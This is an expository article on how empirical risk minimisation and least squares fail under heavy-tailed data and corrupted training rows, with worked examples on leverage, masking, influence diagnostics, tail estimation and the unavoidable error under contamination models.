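# Training on heavy-tailed data and corrupted rows: how empirical risk minimisation fails and what robust training can guarantee

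## Empirical risk minimisation and the assumption behind its guarantees

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard principle for fitting a model to data. It selects, from a fixed class of candidate models, the one with the smallest average loss on the training examples. Ordinary least-squares regression is ERM, and the training of most neural networks is approximately ERM. The usual guarantees that such a model will also do well on new examples assume that no single training example can move the average far. This assumption fails when the data has extreme values, as financial returns do, or when some of the examples are wrong. Statisticians have worried about averages of such data since the early days of their field, but sharp results on how much accuracy the average loses are much more recent. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson,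 2019) surveys these results.

### Loss, risk and excess risk

A training set has n rows. Each row holds features x, a list of numbers, and a label y, the number to predict. A model f turns the features into a prediction f(x), and a loss function scores that prediction against the label. Least squares uses the loss (f(x) − y)².

The risk of a model f is its expected loss on a fresh clean row, R(f) = E(f(X) − Y)². We can't compute it because we don't know the distribution of the rows. ERM instead minimises the empirical risk Rₙ(f), the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the n training rows. If f̂ is the model in the class with the smallest empirical risk and f* is the one with the smallest true risk, then the excess risk, R(f̂) − R(f*), is the extra expected loss from having only a sample to learn from.

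The simplest class contains models that ignore the features and always predict the same constant c. The excess risk of such a model is (c − μ)², where μ is the true mean label. With squared loss, ERM sets c to the average of the training labels, so anything that makes this average a poor estimate of μ also makes ERM perform poorly. Linear regression, where f(x) is a weighted sum of d features, requires estimating d numbers instead of one.

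### Why a low training loss usually means a low risk

For a model fixed in advance, the law of large numbers brings the average loss close to the risk. But ERM searches the whole class for the lowest average, and so tends to land on a model whose average came out low by luck. A proof has to control every model at once. Suppose that Rₙ(f) and R(f) differ by at most t for every f in the class. Then

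R(f̂) ≤ Rₙ(f̂) + t ≤ Rₙ(f*) + t ≤ R(f*) + 2t,

where the middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest average. The excess risk is at most twice the largest gap between average and expectation, the observation from which Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, start their analysis. Learning theorists call this simultaneous closeness uniform convergence. It has other uses too: Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, point out that it allows the training rows to double as a test set when there are none to spare.

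Any such bound can fail on an unlucky sample, so each comes with a failure probability δ, the chance over the draw of the data that the bound does not hold. With δ = 0.001, the bound fails for at most one training set in a thousand.

Bounded losses make the proof easy. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, changing one row shifts the average by at most 1/n, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap above t to 2exp(−2nt²) for any one model. With N models, adding up the N chances (the union bound) gives

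t = √(log(2N/δ) / 2n),

with natural logarithms here and throughout. The number of models enters only through its logarithm, which is why ERM can afford to search large classes. Catoni (2011), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, gives the example of selecting 10 parameters out of 100, which leaves about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate sets. Suppose each set yields one fitted model, and 1,000 held-out rows serve to compare them. At δ = 0.05 the bound for a single model is 0.043, and for all 17 trillion together it is only 0.13. For infinite classes the proofs replace N by some measure of complexity, for instance the number of models it takes to approximate all the others to a given precision.

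Squared loss on unbounded labels can exceed 1, so it violates the assumption that losses lie between 0 and 1. The common alternative is to assume that very large losses are about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution. Brownlees and colleagues wrote that essentially all ERM theory assumes either bounded losses or this rarity of large ones. Hsu and Sabato (2013) made the same point in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, and added that these assumptions severely limit what the theory covers, even in linear regression.

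### Moments and heavy tails

The moment of order p of a variable X is the expectation of |X|ᵖ. The variance σ² needs a finite moment of order 2. The kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare large values, needs order 4. A variable is sub-Gaussian if all its moments exist and grow slowly: for some constant L and every p ≥ 2,

(E|X − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ L√p · σ.

This amounts to tails that fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. For a normal variable L is below 1.

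Heavy-tailed, by contrast, means here that only a few moments are finite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where a value exceeds x with probability x^(−α) for x ≥ 1. Its moments are finite only for orders below the shape parameter α, so a Pareto variable with α = 3 has a variance but no kurtosis. The Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is bell-shaped in the middle and has the same kind of tail on both sides. When it is rescaled to unit variance, about one value in 310 lies more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with one in 1.7 million for the normal distribution. A training set of 1,000 rows will then contain about three such values, all of them valid data.

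Such tails occur in real data. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) found the daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025 consistent with a tail exponent of 3. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) uses the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom as its benchmark after fitting the returns of several stock indices. Høgsgaard and Paudice point to econometrics, network science and large language models as other areas where only low moments can be assumed finite.

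Squaring makes matters worse. If the noise in the labels has tail exponent 3, the squared loss has exponent 1.5, which leaves it a mean but no variance. The simple argument above then has very little to work with. A finer one compares each model with the best model on the same row:

(f(x) − y)² − (f*(x) − y)² = (f(x) − f*(x))² + 2(f(x) − f*(x))(f*(x) − y).

The squared noise has cancelled, so the noise now appears only to the first power. Under suitable conditions on the features, a finite noise variance is then enough for least squares to work most of the time, though it still fails too often.

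### What the average loses when only the variance is finite

Let n independent values have mean μ and variance σ². Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that their average misses μ by more than t by σ²/(nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives an error of

σ/√(nδ).

For normal data the corresponding bound is

σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n).

Both shrink with √n. They differ in what a smaller δ costs: the normal bound grows with the square root of log(1/δ), the sub-Gaussian rate, while the Chebyshev bound grows with the square root of 1/δ itself. For n = 1,000, in units of σ:

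| Failure probability δ | Variance only | Normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.14 |

With 1,000 rows and an allowed failure probability of one in ten, the variance-only guarantee is close to the guarantee for normal data. At one in a thousand, the variance-only guarantee is 1.0σ, no smaller than the standard deviation of a single row, while normal data give 0.12σ. The variance-only guarantee would need about 66,000 rows to reach 0.12σ.

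In the worst case, Chebyshev's inequality is nearly as tight as possible. Catoni proved that for any n and any δ up to about 0.37 there is a distribution with variance σ² on which the sample average misses the true mean by nearly σ/√(nδ) with probability at least δ. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001 his lower bound is 0.999σ. A simple distribution behaves almost exactly this way. Each value is 0, except that with probability one in a million it is +1,000σ or −1,000σ, with either sign equally likely, so the variance is σ². About 999 training sets in 1,000 contain only zeros, and their average is exactly right. The remaining one contains a single huge value, and its average is off by σ.

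The mean squared error of the average does not reflect any of this, because it equals σ²/n for every distribution with variance σ². With normal data, the average is typically off by around 0.03σ on every draw, whereas with the distribution just described it is almost always exact but very far off once in a thousand draws. Catoni remarks that normal data are already the worst case for mean squared error, so anyone who judges estimators by that measure sees no reason to replace the average. He also suggests that the problem stayed hidden for so long because, for a fixed distribution, it disappears as n grows and the central limit theorem makes the average approximately normal.

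This example is more extreme than most real data. Its values are bounded, so it satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition, but only with L above 100. Catoni shows that if the kurtosis is finite and moderate, the average behaves roughly as it would for normal data until δ falls to about 1/n, and deteriorates only for smaller δ. Student t data with 3 degrees of freedom behave similarly despite their infinite kurtosis. With 1,000 rows, the error that the average exceeds once in a thousand draws is close to the normal figure, but the error it exceeds once in a million draws is roughly 0.75σ, against 0.15σ for normal data.

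One in a million may sound too rare to matter, but the search over models uses up small probabilities quickly. To compare the 17 trillion candidates above with an overall δ of 0.05, the union bound needs each single average to fail with probability below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. With normal losses and 1,000 rows, that costs an error of 0.26σ. With only a variance the same argument gives about 590,000σ, which is no guarantee at all. (The union bound is pessimistic here, since the averages of similar models move together, but no refinement of it makes a heavy tail light.)

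Lugosi and Mendelson compare ERM's guarantees for linear regression under weak moment assumptions and under sub-Gaussian ones. In the first case, the features are uncorrelated, with unit variance in every direction and slightly more than two well-behaved moments, and the noise is independent of them with variance σ². Standard methods can then guarantee ERM a coefficient error no better than order σ√(d/n)/δ, except with probability δ plus a term exponentially small in d. Going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.001 multiplies this bound by 100. If features and noise are sub-Gaussian, ERM gets essentially the best possible trade-off between accuracy and confidence. Other estimators, including median-of-means, achieve the sub-Gaussian rate assuming only a finite variance, so the problem comes more from averaging than from the data.

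Heavy tails in the features can even reduce the typical error. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data*, studied regularised linear regression on features with infinite variance (tail exponent α below 2) and sub-Gaussian label noise. With κ rows per feature, the median prediction error falls as κ^(−1/α), faster than the κ^(−1/2) of normal features, because a row with a huge feature value and an uncorrupted label determines the matching coefficient very precisely. But the chance of an error above a fixed size falls only as 1/κ, whereas with normal features it falls exponentially. At α = 1, ten times as many rows cut both the median error and the chance of a large error tenfold. The large errors occur when a new row has an extreme value in a feature whose coefficient the training rows did not determine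 precisely. The derivation uses the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but simulations with 128 features agreed closely with it.

### Extreme rows and wrong rows

So far we have assumed that every training row comes from the distribution of interest. The other problem is that some rows may not, for example because someone mistyped a label, a sensor broke or somebody planted an example. The corruption fraction ε is the share of training rows that may be wrong in any way.

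One label in 1,000 that is off by 1,000σ moves the average by σ, whether it records a real catastrophe or a misplaced decimal point. But a genuine value of that size appears only in a rare bad training set, the probability of which is measured by δ, whereas an adversary can put a false one into every training set. The error from genuine extremes also goes to zero as n grows. If ε stays fixed, a larger training set contains more corrupted rows, and some error generally remains however large n is.

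Corrupted rows and genuine extreme values also call for different remedies. Deleting corrupted rows improves the estimate, but deleting genuine extremes changes what is being estimated. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 3, the top 1% of values carry 4.6% of the total, and an average without them is about 3.7% too low at any sample size. Catoni therefore warns against confusing his problem with that of classical robust statistics. He wants the mean of the full distribution, extremes included, and cuts off far fewer values than would be sensible for a contaminated normal sample. Hsu and Sabato likewise aim at good performance on the distribution that generated the data, not a cleaner version of it. A single extreme value isn't enough to tell which situation one is in, so the distinction has to come from knowledge of how the rows were collected or from an explicit assumption.

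## How bad rows spoil a fitted model, and how to recognise it

Least squares has an explicit solution, so we can trace exactly what a bad row does to it. For a line through the origin with one feature, the slope with the smallest squared error is

b = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ².

We call the denominator the feature term because it depends only on the features, and the numerator the cross term because it multiplies features by labels. With d features, the cross term is a list of d sums, the feature term is a d × d matrix, and the solution is β̂ = (Σxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σxᵢyᵢ.

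The running example has ten rows, with x = 1, 2, …, 10 and y = 2x. The feature term (the sum of x²) is 385 and the cross term (the sum of xy) is 770, so the fitted slope is 770/385 = 2.

### Heavy-tailed label noise

Suppose each label yᵢ is the true value plus noise zᵢ. The noise doesn't affect the feature term Σxᵢ², but it adds Σxᵢzᵢ to the cross term Σxᵢyᵢ, so the slope is off by Σxᵢzᵢ/Σxᵢ². If the noise has heavy tails, one huge zᵢ can dominate Σxᵢzᵢ.

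Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, prove how bad this can get. For any δ up to 1/4 and enough rows (at least a constant multiple of d and of log(1/δ)), there is a noise distribution with variance σ² for which least squares misses the true coefficients by at least order

σ√(d/(nδ))

with probability at least δ/2. The features in their example are independent coin flips, ±1, so they cause no trouble. The noise is zero except that it equals +σ√(n/(2δ)) or −σ√(n/(2δ)) with probability δ/n each. With probability at least δ, exactly one of the n rows has nonzero noise. That row adds a vector of length √d · σ√(n/(2δ)) to the cross term, and dividing by the feature term, which is close to n in every direction, leaves an error of about σ√(d/(2nδ)). The small chance that the feature term is not close to n accounts for the drop from δ to δ/2.

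With 1,000 rows, 10 features and δ = 0.001, each row has a 1 in 500,000 chance of having noise of ±707σ. About two training sets in 1,000 contain such a row, and their fitted coefficients are off by roughly 2.2σ. With sub-Gaussian noise, the error at the same δ would be of order 0.2σ.

### Heavy-tailed features

An extreme feature value is squared in the feature term. This does no harm if its label is right and the linear model holds exactly. Adding the correct row (100, 200) to the ten rows leaves the slope at 2. If the labels were noisy, the extra row would make the estimated slope about five times more precise. Takanami and colleagues found the same benefit in their analysis of features with infinite variance.

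A genuine row with an extreme x can distort the fit when the linear model is only an approximation. Suppose that y levels off at 20 for large x, and that one row in 1,000 in the population is (100, 20), while the rest are spread evenly over the ten original rows. The slope that minimises the risk is then 1.63. Fitting the ten original rows gives a slope of 2, and adding one (100, 20) row lowers it to 0.27. Both samples contain only genuine rows, but the average of x² is 38.5 in the first and 944 in the second, compared with 48 in the population.

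The feature term can also be too small. Pensia and colleagues note that features can have unit variance in every direction and yet be zero in almost every sample, so the training rows contain no information about the coefficients. They rule this out by assuming the fourth moment in each direction is at most a constant times the squared variance.

### Corrupted labels

Changing the last label from 20 to −180 leaves the feature term at 385 but lowers the cross term by 10 × 200, from 770 to −1,230. The slope changes from 2 to −3.19, so one wrong label in ten has reversed its sign. Lowering the first label, at x = 1, by the same 200 reduces the cross term by only 200 and leaves the slope at 1.48.

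Leverage measures this difference between rows. The leverage of row i is

hᵢ = xᵢ² / Σxⱼ²,

or xᵢᵀ(Σxⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹xᵢ with d features. It is the amount by which the fitted value at row i moves when the label of row i moves by one. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all n rows add up to d. The row at x = 10 has leverage 0.26 and the row at x = 1 has 0.003. A leverage point is a row with leverage far above the average, d/n.

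### Rows corrupted in both features and label

Adding the row (100, 0) to the ten original rows raises the feature term from 385 to 10,385 but leaves the cross term unchanged, because the new row's label is zero. The slope therefore falls to 0.074. The new row has leverage 0.96, so it determines the fit almost alone.

Anyone who can choose both the features and the label of a single row can bring the fitted slope close to any value they want. The row (1,000, −3,000) produces a slope of −2.998, and a row (M, cM) produces a slope close to c when M is large.

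The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupted rows that can push it arbitrarily far. For least squares, one row is enough, so the breakdown point with n training rows is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. The median of n numbers stays within the range of the good values as long as fewer than half are bad. Absolute loss and Huber loss reduce the effect of wrong labels, but a single row whose features are also wrong can still move the fit arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is a crude measure because it ignores errors that are large but bounded.

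In simulations, Pensia and colleagues found that heavy tails and corruption affect least squares differently. They fitted 40 coefficients, with a true vector of length 1, to 200 rows, and repeated this 50,000 times. In the first experiment, features and noise came from a symmetric Pareto-type distribution with tail exponent 2, just too heavy for a finite variance. The largest least-squares error was about 37. In the second, the features had lighter tails (exponent 4), but they set 20 of the labels to 200 and, in ten of those rows, every feature to 10. The errors then ranged from 18 to 150. Even the smallest of these errors made the coefficients useless, as one should expect when every training set contains the bad rows.

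### Where ERM holds up: 0–1 loss

All of these failures need a loss that can grow without limit. Classification has a natural loss that can't. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so replacing a fraction ε of the rows, features and all, changes the average loss of any classifier by at most ε. Let Rₙ be the average on the original clean rows and R̃ₙ the average on the corrupted ones. Since f̂ minimises R̃ₙ,

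Rₙ(f̂) ≤ R̃ₙ(f̂) + ε

≤ R̃ₙ(f*) + ε

≤ Rₙ(f*) + 2ε.

If every model in the class has an average loss on the clean data within t of its true risk, then R(f̂) ≤ R(f*) + 2ε + 2t, where ε is the fraction of corrupted rows. With 3% of rows corrupted, ERM loses at most six percentage points of accuracy beyond sampling error.

In general, ERM can't guarantee an error rate below 2ε when a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives an example with rules that depend only on how many of a row's binary features equal 1. For each count, ERM predicts the majority label. An adversary picks a set of counts that together cover a fraction 2ε of the population and flips just over half of the labels at each one. The adversary has then flipped slightly more than a fraction ε of all labels, and the fitted rule is wrong on that whole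 2ε of the population.

No method that outputs a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2ε when an adversary can corrupt a fraction ε of the data. Blanc (2026) recounts the argument in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. Suppose two classifiers disagree only on one input, which makes up a fraction 2ε of the population. By corrupting half of its occurrences, the adversary can make that input's labels look like coin flips whichever classifier is correct. A deterministic classifier must give the input one label, so it may be wrong on the entire 2ε. Blanc proved that classifiers allowed to randomise their answers can achieve an error of 1.5ε, or ε if the learner knows the distribution of clean features.

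In these examples, the adversary gains its advantage by concentrating the errors. If instead every label flips independently with the same probability q < 1/2, a classifier with true error r disagrees, on average, with a fraction q + (1 − 2q)r of the noisy labels. Because this fraction rises with r, the best classifier still has the lowest expected disagreement, and ERM finds it given enough rows. In the bound Diochnos presents, the number of rows needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)², which is 2.8 at q = 0.2 and 25 at q = 0.4.

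This robustness is of little use in practice, because minimising the 0–1 loss is computationally hard even for very simple classes, such as the rules that predict "yes" exactly when every feature in some chosen set equals 1. Diochnos presents Angluin and Laird's proof that finding the rule of this kind with the fewest disagreements with the training labels is NP-hard. The proof turns any network into a training set on which the best rule corresponds to the smallest set of nodes touching every link, and finding that set is a classic hard problem. ERM with 0–1 loss is therefore not a general method, although other algorithms can learn these rules efficiently when labels are flipped at random.

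Practitioners usually replace the 0–1 loss with a convex loss, such as the logistic or hinge loss, because convex functions are easier to minimise. A convex function on the whole line is either constant or unbounded, so every useful convex loss is unbounded, and the three-line proof, which relies on a bounded loss, no longer applies. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), with labels y = ±1. Under the model f(x) = x, a row with x = 1,000 and the wrong label −1 has a hinge loss of 1,001. Among 1,000 rows, that row raises the average hinge loss by about 1, but the average 0–1 loss by only 0.001.

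### Residuals, leverage and masking

The obvious way to look for bad rows is to plot the residuals, the differences between labels and fitted values. This works for the corrupted label in the ten-row example, where the row (10, −180) has a residual of −148 and no other residual exceeds 47 in absolute value.

Looking for large residuals fails for the added row (100, 0). The slope of 0.074 predicts 7.4 there, so the residual is only −7.4. Seven of the ten good rows have residuals larger in size, up to 19.3. If the added row is (1,000, −3,000), its residual is −1.9, smaller than that of every good row. Statisticians call this masking. The bad rows pull the fit so close to themselves that their residuals look normal, and the good rows look like the outliers. A neural network large enough to fit wrong labels exactly is an extreme case, since it leaves no residuals to inspect.

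The residual rᵢ of row i equals (1 − hᵢ) times the error that a fit without that row would make on it, where hᵢ is the row's leverage. Dividing the bad row's residual of −7.4 by 1 − 0.963 gives −200, the error of the correct slope on that row. Deleting row i subtracts exactly (Σxⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) from the coefficients. A plot of residuals against leverage therefore reveals an isolated bad row that a plot of residuals alone would miss.

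This check can fail when there are two bad rows. With two copies of (100, 0) added, the slope is 0.038. Removing one copy raises it only to 0.074, whereas removing both restores it to 2. The corrected residual of each bad row is now −7.4, against 19.7 for the good row at x = 10. An analyst who deleted the two rows with the largest residuals would remove (9, 18) and (10, 20), lowering the slope further to 0.020.

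Bad rows can also mask each other's leverage. If k rows have identical features, none of them can have leverage above 1/k. In a training set with 1,000 rows and 40 features, the average leverage is 0.04, so 50 identical planted rows would each have leverage of at most 0.02, half the average, however far they lie from the other rows.

### Refitting without the most influential rows

A more direct check is whether removing a few rows would change the conclusion. Trying every subset is feasible only for tiny data sets, so Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give each row an approximate influence score, remove the rows with the highest scores and refit. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, they found that removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

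A result like this shows that a small amount of corruption in the wrong place would overturn the conclusion, not that the household's data are wrong. Broderick and colleagues show that when the effect is small relative to the noise in the data, such sensitivity can arise without gross outliers, and even when the model is exactly right. Standard errors don't reveal it, because they shrink as the sample grows and this sensitivity does not.

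The check can also miss a few rows that do control the fit, which is the more dangerous mistake here. For least squares, the influence score omits the deletion formula's division by 1 − hᵢ, so it is far too small for the rows with the most leverage. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, generated 1,000 rows around a line with slope −1 and added one row at x = y = 1,000,000, which changed the fitted slope to almost +1. The method based on influence scores chose an ordinary row to drop, and refitting without it left the slope positive.

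Exact deletion effects fix that case but not masking within groups. In another test, Huang and colleagues added ten rows near x = 25 to 1,000 rows with slope −1, and the overall slope became 0.52. Ranking rows by their individual effects, exact or approximate, selected a mixture of good and planted rows, and removing the top ten did not make the slope negative again. Both rankings also failed on real gene-expression data, where removing 172 of the 65,539 rows is enough to reverse the sign of the slope, but removing as many as 656 rows chosen by either ranking did not reverse it.

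The method that passed all their tests removes one row at a time and recomputes every exact deletion effect after each removal. In the example with two copies of (100, 0), removing the first copy brings a small gain, and the second then stands out. The method took 76 seconds on 75,000 rows with 50 features, compared with 0.05 seconds for a single ranking, but this is still practical for linear regression. Huang and colleagues found no realistic data on which it failed, but they describe artificial arrangements that defeat it. Someone planting rows on purpose could use those arrangements, so the method is better suited to finding accidental errors than deliberate attacks.

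Even an exact answer leaves open how much influence is too much. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) derives what to expect from clean data in linear regression. For a set of fixed size, the largest influence follows a Fréchet distribution, which has a heavy tail, if the features or residuals are heavy-tailed. If both are light-tailed, it follows a Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls exponentially. The test sets the suspicious rows aside, splits the remaining data into blocks, finds the largest influence in each block and fits the appropriate distribution to these maxima. It then gives the probability that influence as large as that observed would arise naturally. With heavy tails, even a huge influence may be unremarkable. Someone still has to judge how heavy the tails are, and bad rows left in the blocks would make excessive influence look normal.

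### Hill plots

The usual tool for judging tails is the Hill estimator. It takes the k largest values in a sample of positive numbers and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next largest value:

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ log(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), for i = 1, …, k,

where X₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest value. For a Pareto tail with exponent α, ξ̂ estimates 1/α, so a value near 0.33 suggests an exponent of 3. One can apply it to the sizes of the residuals or to each feature. The result depends on k. As *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) explains, a small k makes the estimate erratic, and a large k biases it by including values that don't belong to the tail. A Hill plot shows ξ̂ for many values of k, and the standard advice, according to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), is to read off the estimate where the curve is flat.

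Sometimes a Hill plot has no clear plateau, as *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (2023) shows. For the same data, maximum likelihood, another common method, gave an estimate of the tail index that also depended on the cutoff, rising from 1.28 to 1.67 when the cutoff rose from the top 20% of values to the top 10%.

The Hill estimator always returns a positive number, so it always suggests a Pareto-like tail, even when the data don't have one. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) shows this with simulated log-normal data, for which the correct value of ξ is zero. A Hill plot can therefore be used to estimate how heavy a tail is only if the tail is already known to be heavy. To check whether a tail is heavy, *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) suggests plotting the logarithms of the largest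 values against the quantiles of an exponential distribution. A heavy tail gives a roughly straight line with slope 1/α.

Neither plot separates genuine extremes from errors. If a misplaced decimal point multiplies one of the top 50 values by 1,000, ξ̂ at k = 50 rises by log(1,000)/50, or 0.14. A tail with exponent 3 would then appear to have exponent 2.1.

### Spread over resamples

The bootstrap draws n rows from the training set with replacement, refits the model and repeats this many times. If the results vary widely, a few rows probably matter too much. With the ten good rows and one copy of (100, 0), about 35% of resamples leave out the bad row and give a slope of exactly 2. All the others give 0.18 or less, so the slopes form two separate clusters, which is a clear warning that the fit depends too much on a few rows.

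The warning disappears as the number of bad rows grows. When k bad rows make up a small share of the data, a resample misses all of them with probability about e⁻ᵏ. With ten bad rows in a large training set, that is about one resample in 22,000, so almost every refit includes some bad rows, and the refits can give nearly the same wrong answer.

Resampling also cannot reveal extremes that are missing from the training set. In the earlier example of an average that is off by σ once in 1,000 training sets, the other 999 sets consist entirely of zeros. Every resample of such a set is also all zeros, so the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty is zero. No diagnostic computed from those rows could detect the extremes, so any guarantee against them requires an assumption about the distribution.

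## Stating what may be wrong with the data, and the error that then remains

No method works against every kind of bad data, so a robustness guarantee always comes with a model of what may be wrong. The model specifies what the clean distribution may look like, which parts of a row may be wrong, and how much an adversary knows when choosing the errors. It also determines an error that no method can get below, however many rows it has. Two methods with the same guaranteed error can be very different if one guarantee allows wrong features and the other only wrong labels.

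### Models of the trouble

With **heavy tails but no corruption**, every row is a genuine, independent draw from a distribution with only a few finite moments. Insurance claims fit this model because many are small and a rare few are catastrophic. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) gives another example, satellite positioning, where occasional signal loss causes huge errors that users still want to account for.

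**Huber contamination.** In Peter Huber's 1964 model, each row comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow (1 − ε)P + εQ. For example, 3% of the respondents to an online survey might be bots. The bots can give any answers, but they can't see or delete the genuine responses.

**Strong contamination.** The adversary sees all the rows and replaces any fraction ε of them. An employee with write access to a customer database could do this. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that this adversary, unlike Huber's, can choose the errors after seeing the sample and can remove good rows. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) also describes a model between Huber's and strong contamination, in which the rows come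 from a distribution within ε of the clean one in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A clinic that tends to lose the records of its sickest patients fits this model, because good rows disappear but nobody picks them after looking at the whole sample.

**Label corruption that may depend on the features.** The features are all correct. Each label is clean with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise drawn from an arbitrary distribution that may differ for each x. For example, annotators may sometimes label huskies as wolves.

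**Label corruption is independent of the features** when the errors have the same distribution whatever the features are. For example, random bursts of interference might add error to some of a meter's readings, or a misaligned spreadsheet might give some rows the label of another row picked at random.

An adversary under strong contamination can do nearly everything that the other corruption models allow, so a guarantee against strong contamination also covers those models, apart from small differences in how bad rows are counted. A guarantee that assumes errors are independent of the features does not extend to errors that depend on them.

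### The error that no method can avoid

Suppose we know only that the clean data have variance at most σ². Imagine that every clean value is 0 and that an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of them with the value σ/√ε. Now imagine instead that nobody has touched the data, and that a fraction ε of the population really does have the value σ/√ε. The variance of this population is σ²(1 − ε), so the assumption allows it. The data look exactly the same in both cases, but the true mean is 0 in one and

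ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε

in the other. Whatever number a method returns, it is wrong by at least σ√ε/2 in one of the two cases.

With ε = 1%, the suspicious rows lie at 10σ and the true mean is either 0 or 0.1σ. A training set of 1,000 rows contains about ten such rows. Deleting them gives the right estimate if they are corrupted and an estimate 0.1σ too low if they are genuine. Keeping them gives an estimate 0.1σ too high if they are corrupted.

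More data does not reduce this error, because 10,000 such rows in a million are just as ambiguous as ten in 1,000. The ordinary sampling error, σ/√n, does shrink, from 0.1σ for 100 rows to 0.01σ for 10,000. With 1% corruption and more than a few thousand rows, cleaning the data reduces the total error more than collecting more data of the same quality.

Stronger assumptions about the clean data reduce the unavoidable error, because they limit how far away a genuine fraction ε can lie. If (E|X − μ|ᵏ)^(1/k) is at most s, a fraction ε can lie at a distance of about s/ε^(1/k), and it shifts the mean by

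s · ε^(1−1/k).

For sub-Gaussian data, the distance grows only as √log(1/ε), so the shift is of order σε√log(1/ε). For data known to be exactly normal, it is of order σε. With constant factors dropped and s = σ = 1, the unavoidable errors are:

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
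| Finite fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.11 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Normal | ε | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the bounds for finite variance, sub-Gaussian and normal data are the best possible up to constant factors, since known methods achieve them.

The normal case needs a different argument, because a normal distribution can't have an extra group of rows far out in its tail. If two normal distributions have the same variance and slightly different means, an adversary can add rows to either one where the other has the higher density. Both mixtures can then have the same density, proportional to the larger of the two original densities at each point. This is possible when the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most ε/(1 − ε), which for small ε allows a gap of about 2.5εσ between their means.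 No method can tell the mixtures apart, so every method can be wrong by half that gap, or 0.0127σ when ε = 1%. In large samples under Huber contamination, the sample median's error is no larger than this.

In this construction, about 99% of the corrupted rows lie within three standard deviations of the mean. They cause error because there are slightly too many of them on one side, so no rule for deleting outliers would identify them.

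Without any assumption about the clean data, corruption can remove all information about the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of distributions in which only the mean has positive probability, and that probability is ε. In clean data, the first value to appear twice is exactly the mean, but an adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the rows can remove every copy of it.

A method is consistent if its error goes to zero as the number of rows grows. At a fixed ε, no method is consistent under Huber contamination, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls the model "quite pessimistic" for this reason. Researchers have therefore looked for realistic restrictions on the adversary that make consistency possible. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) finds that consistency is possible when data go missing selectively, which it treats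 as a restricted form of Huber contamination. For regression, an obvious restriction to try is assuming that the features are clean.

### Regression with clean features and wrong labels

When the clean features are normal with known covariance and the noise is normal with variance σ², Huber contamination of both features and labels limits the best possible error in the coefficients to order σ(√(d/n) + ε). Under strong contamination, Pensia and colleagues screen the features and then fit with the Huber loss, which brings the corruption term within a factor √log(1/ε) of σε. If the features have only k finite moments, with k ≥ 4, their method's corruption term is of order σε^(1−1/k), which matches a known lower bound.

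Until recently, clean features did not seem to improve on an error of σε. Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, proved that when only labels are corrupted, ERM with a convex loss that grows at most linearly has an error of order r + ε, where r is its error on clean data. The paper also claimed a matching lower bound, which would make corrupting only the labels as harmful as corrupting whole rows.

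In April 2026, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, showed that this lower bound is wrong. They assumed normal features and a constant corruption rate, so that every row has the same probability ε of a bad label, though the bad label itself may depend on the features. The best possible error is then of order

σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

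where e is 2.718. The second term goes to zero as n grows, even at a fixed ε, so consistent estimation is possible.

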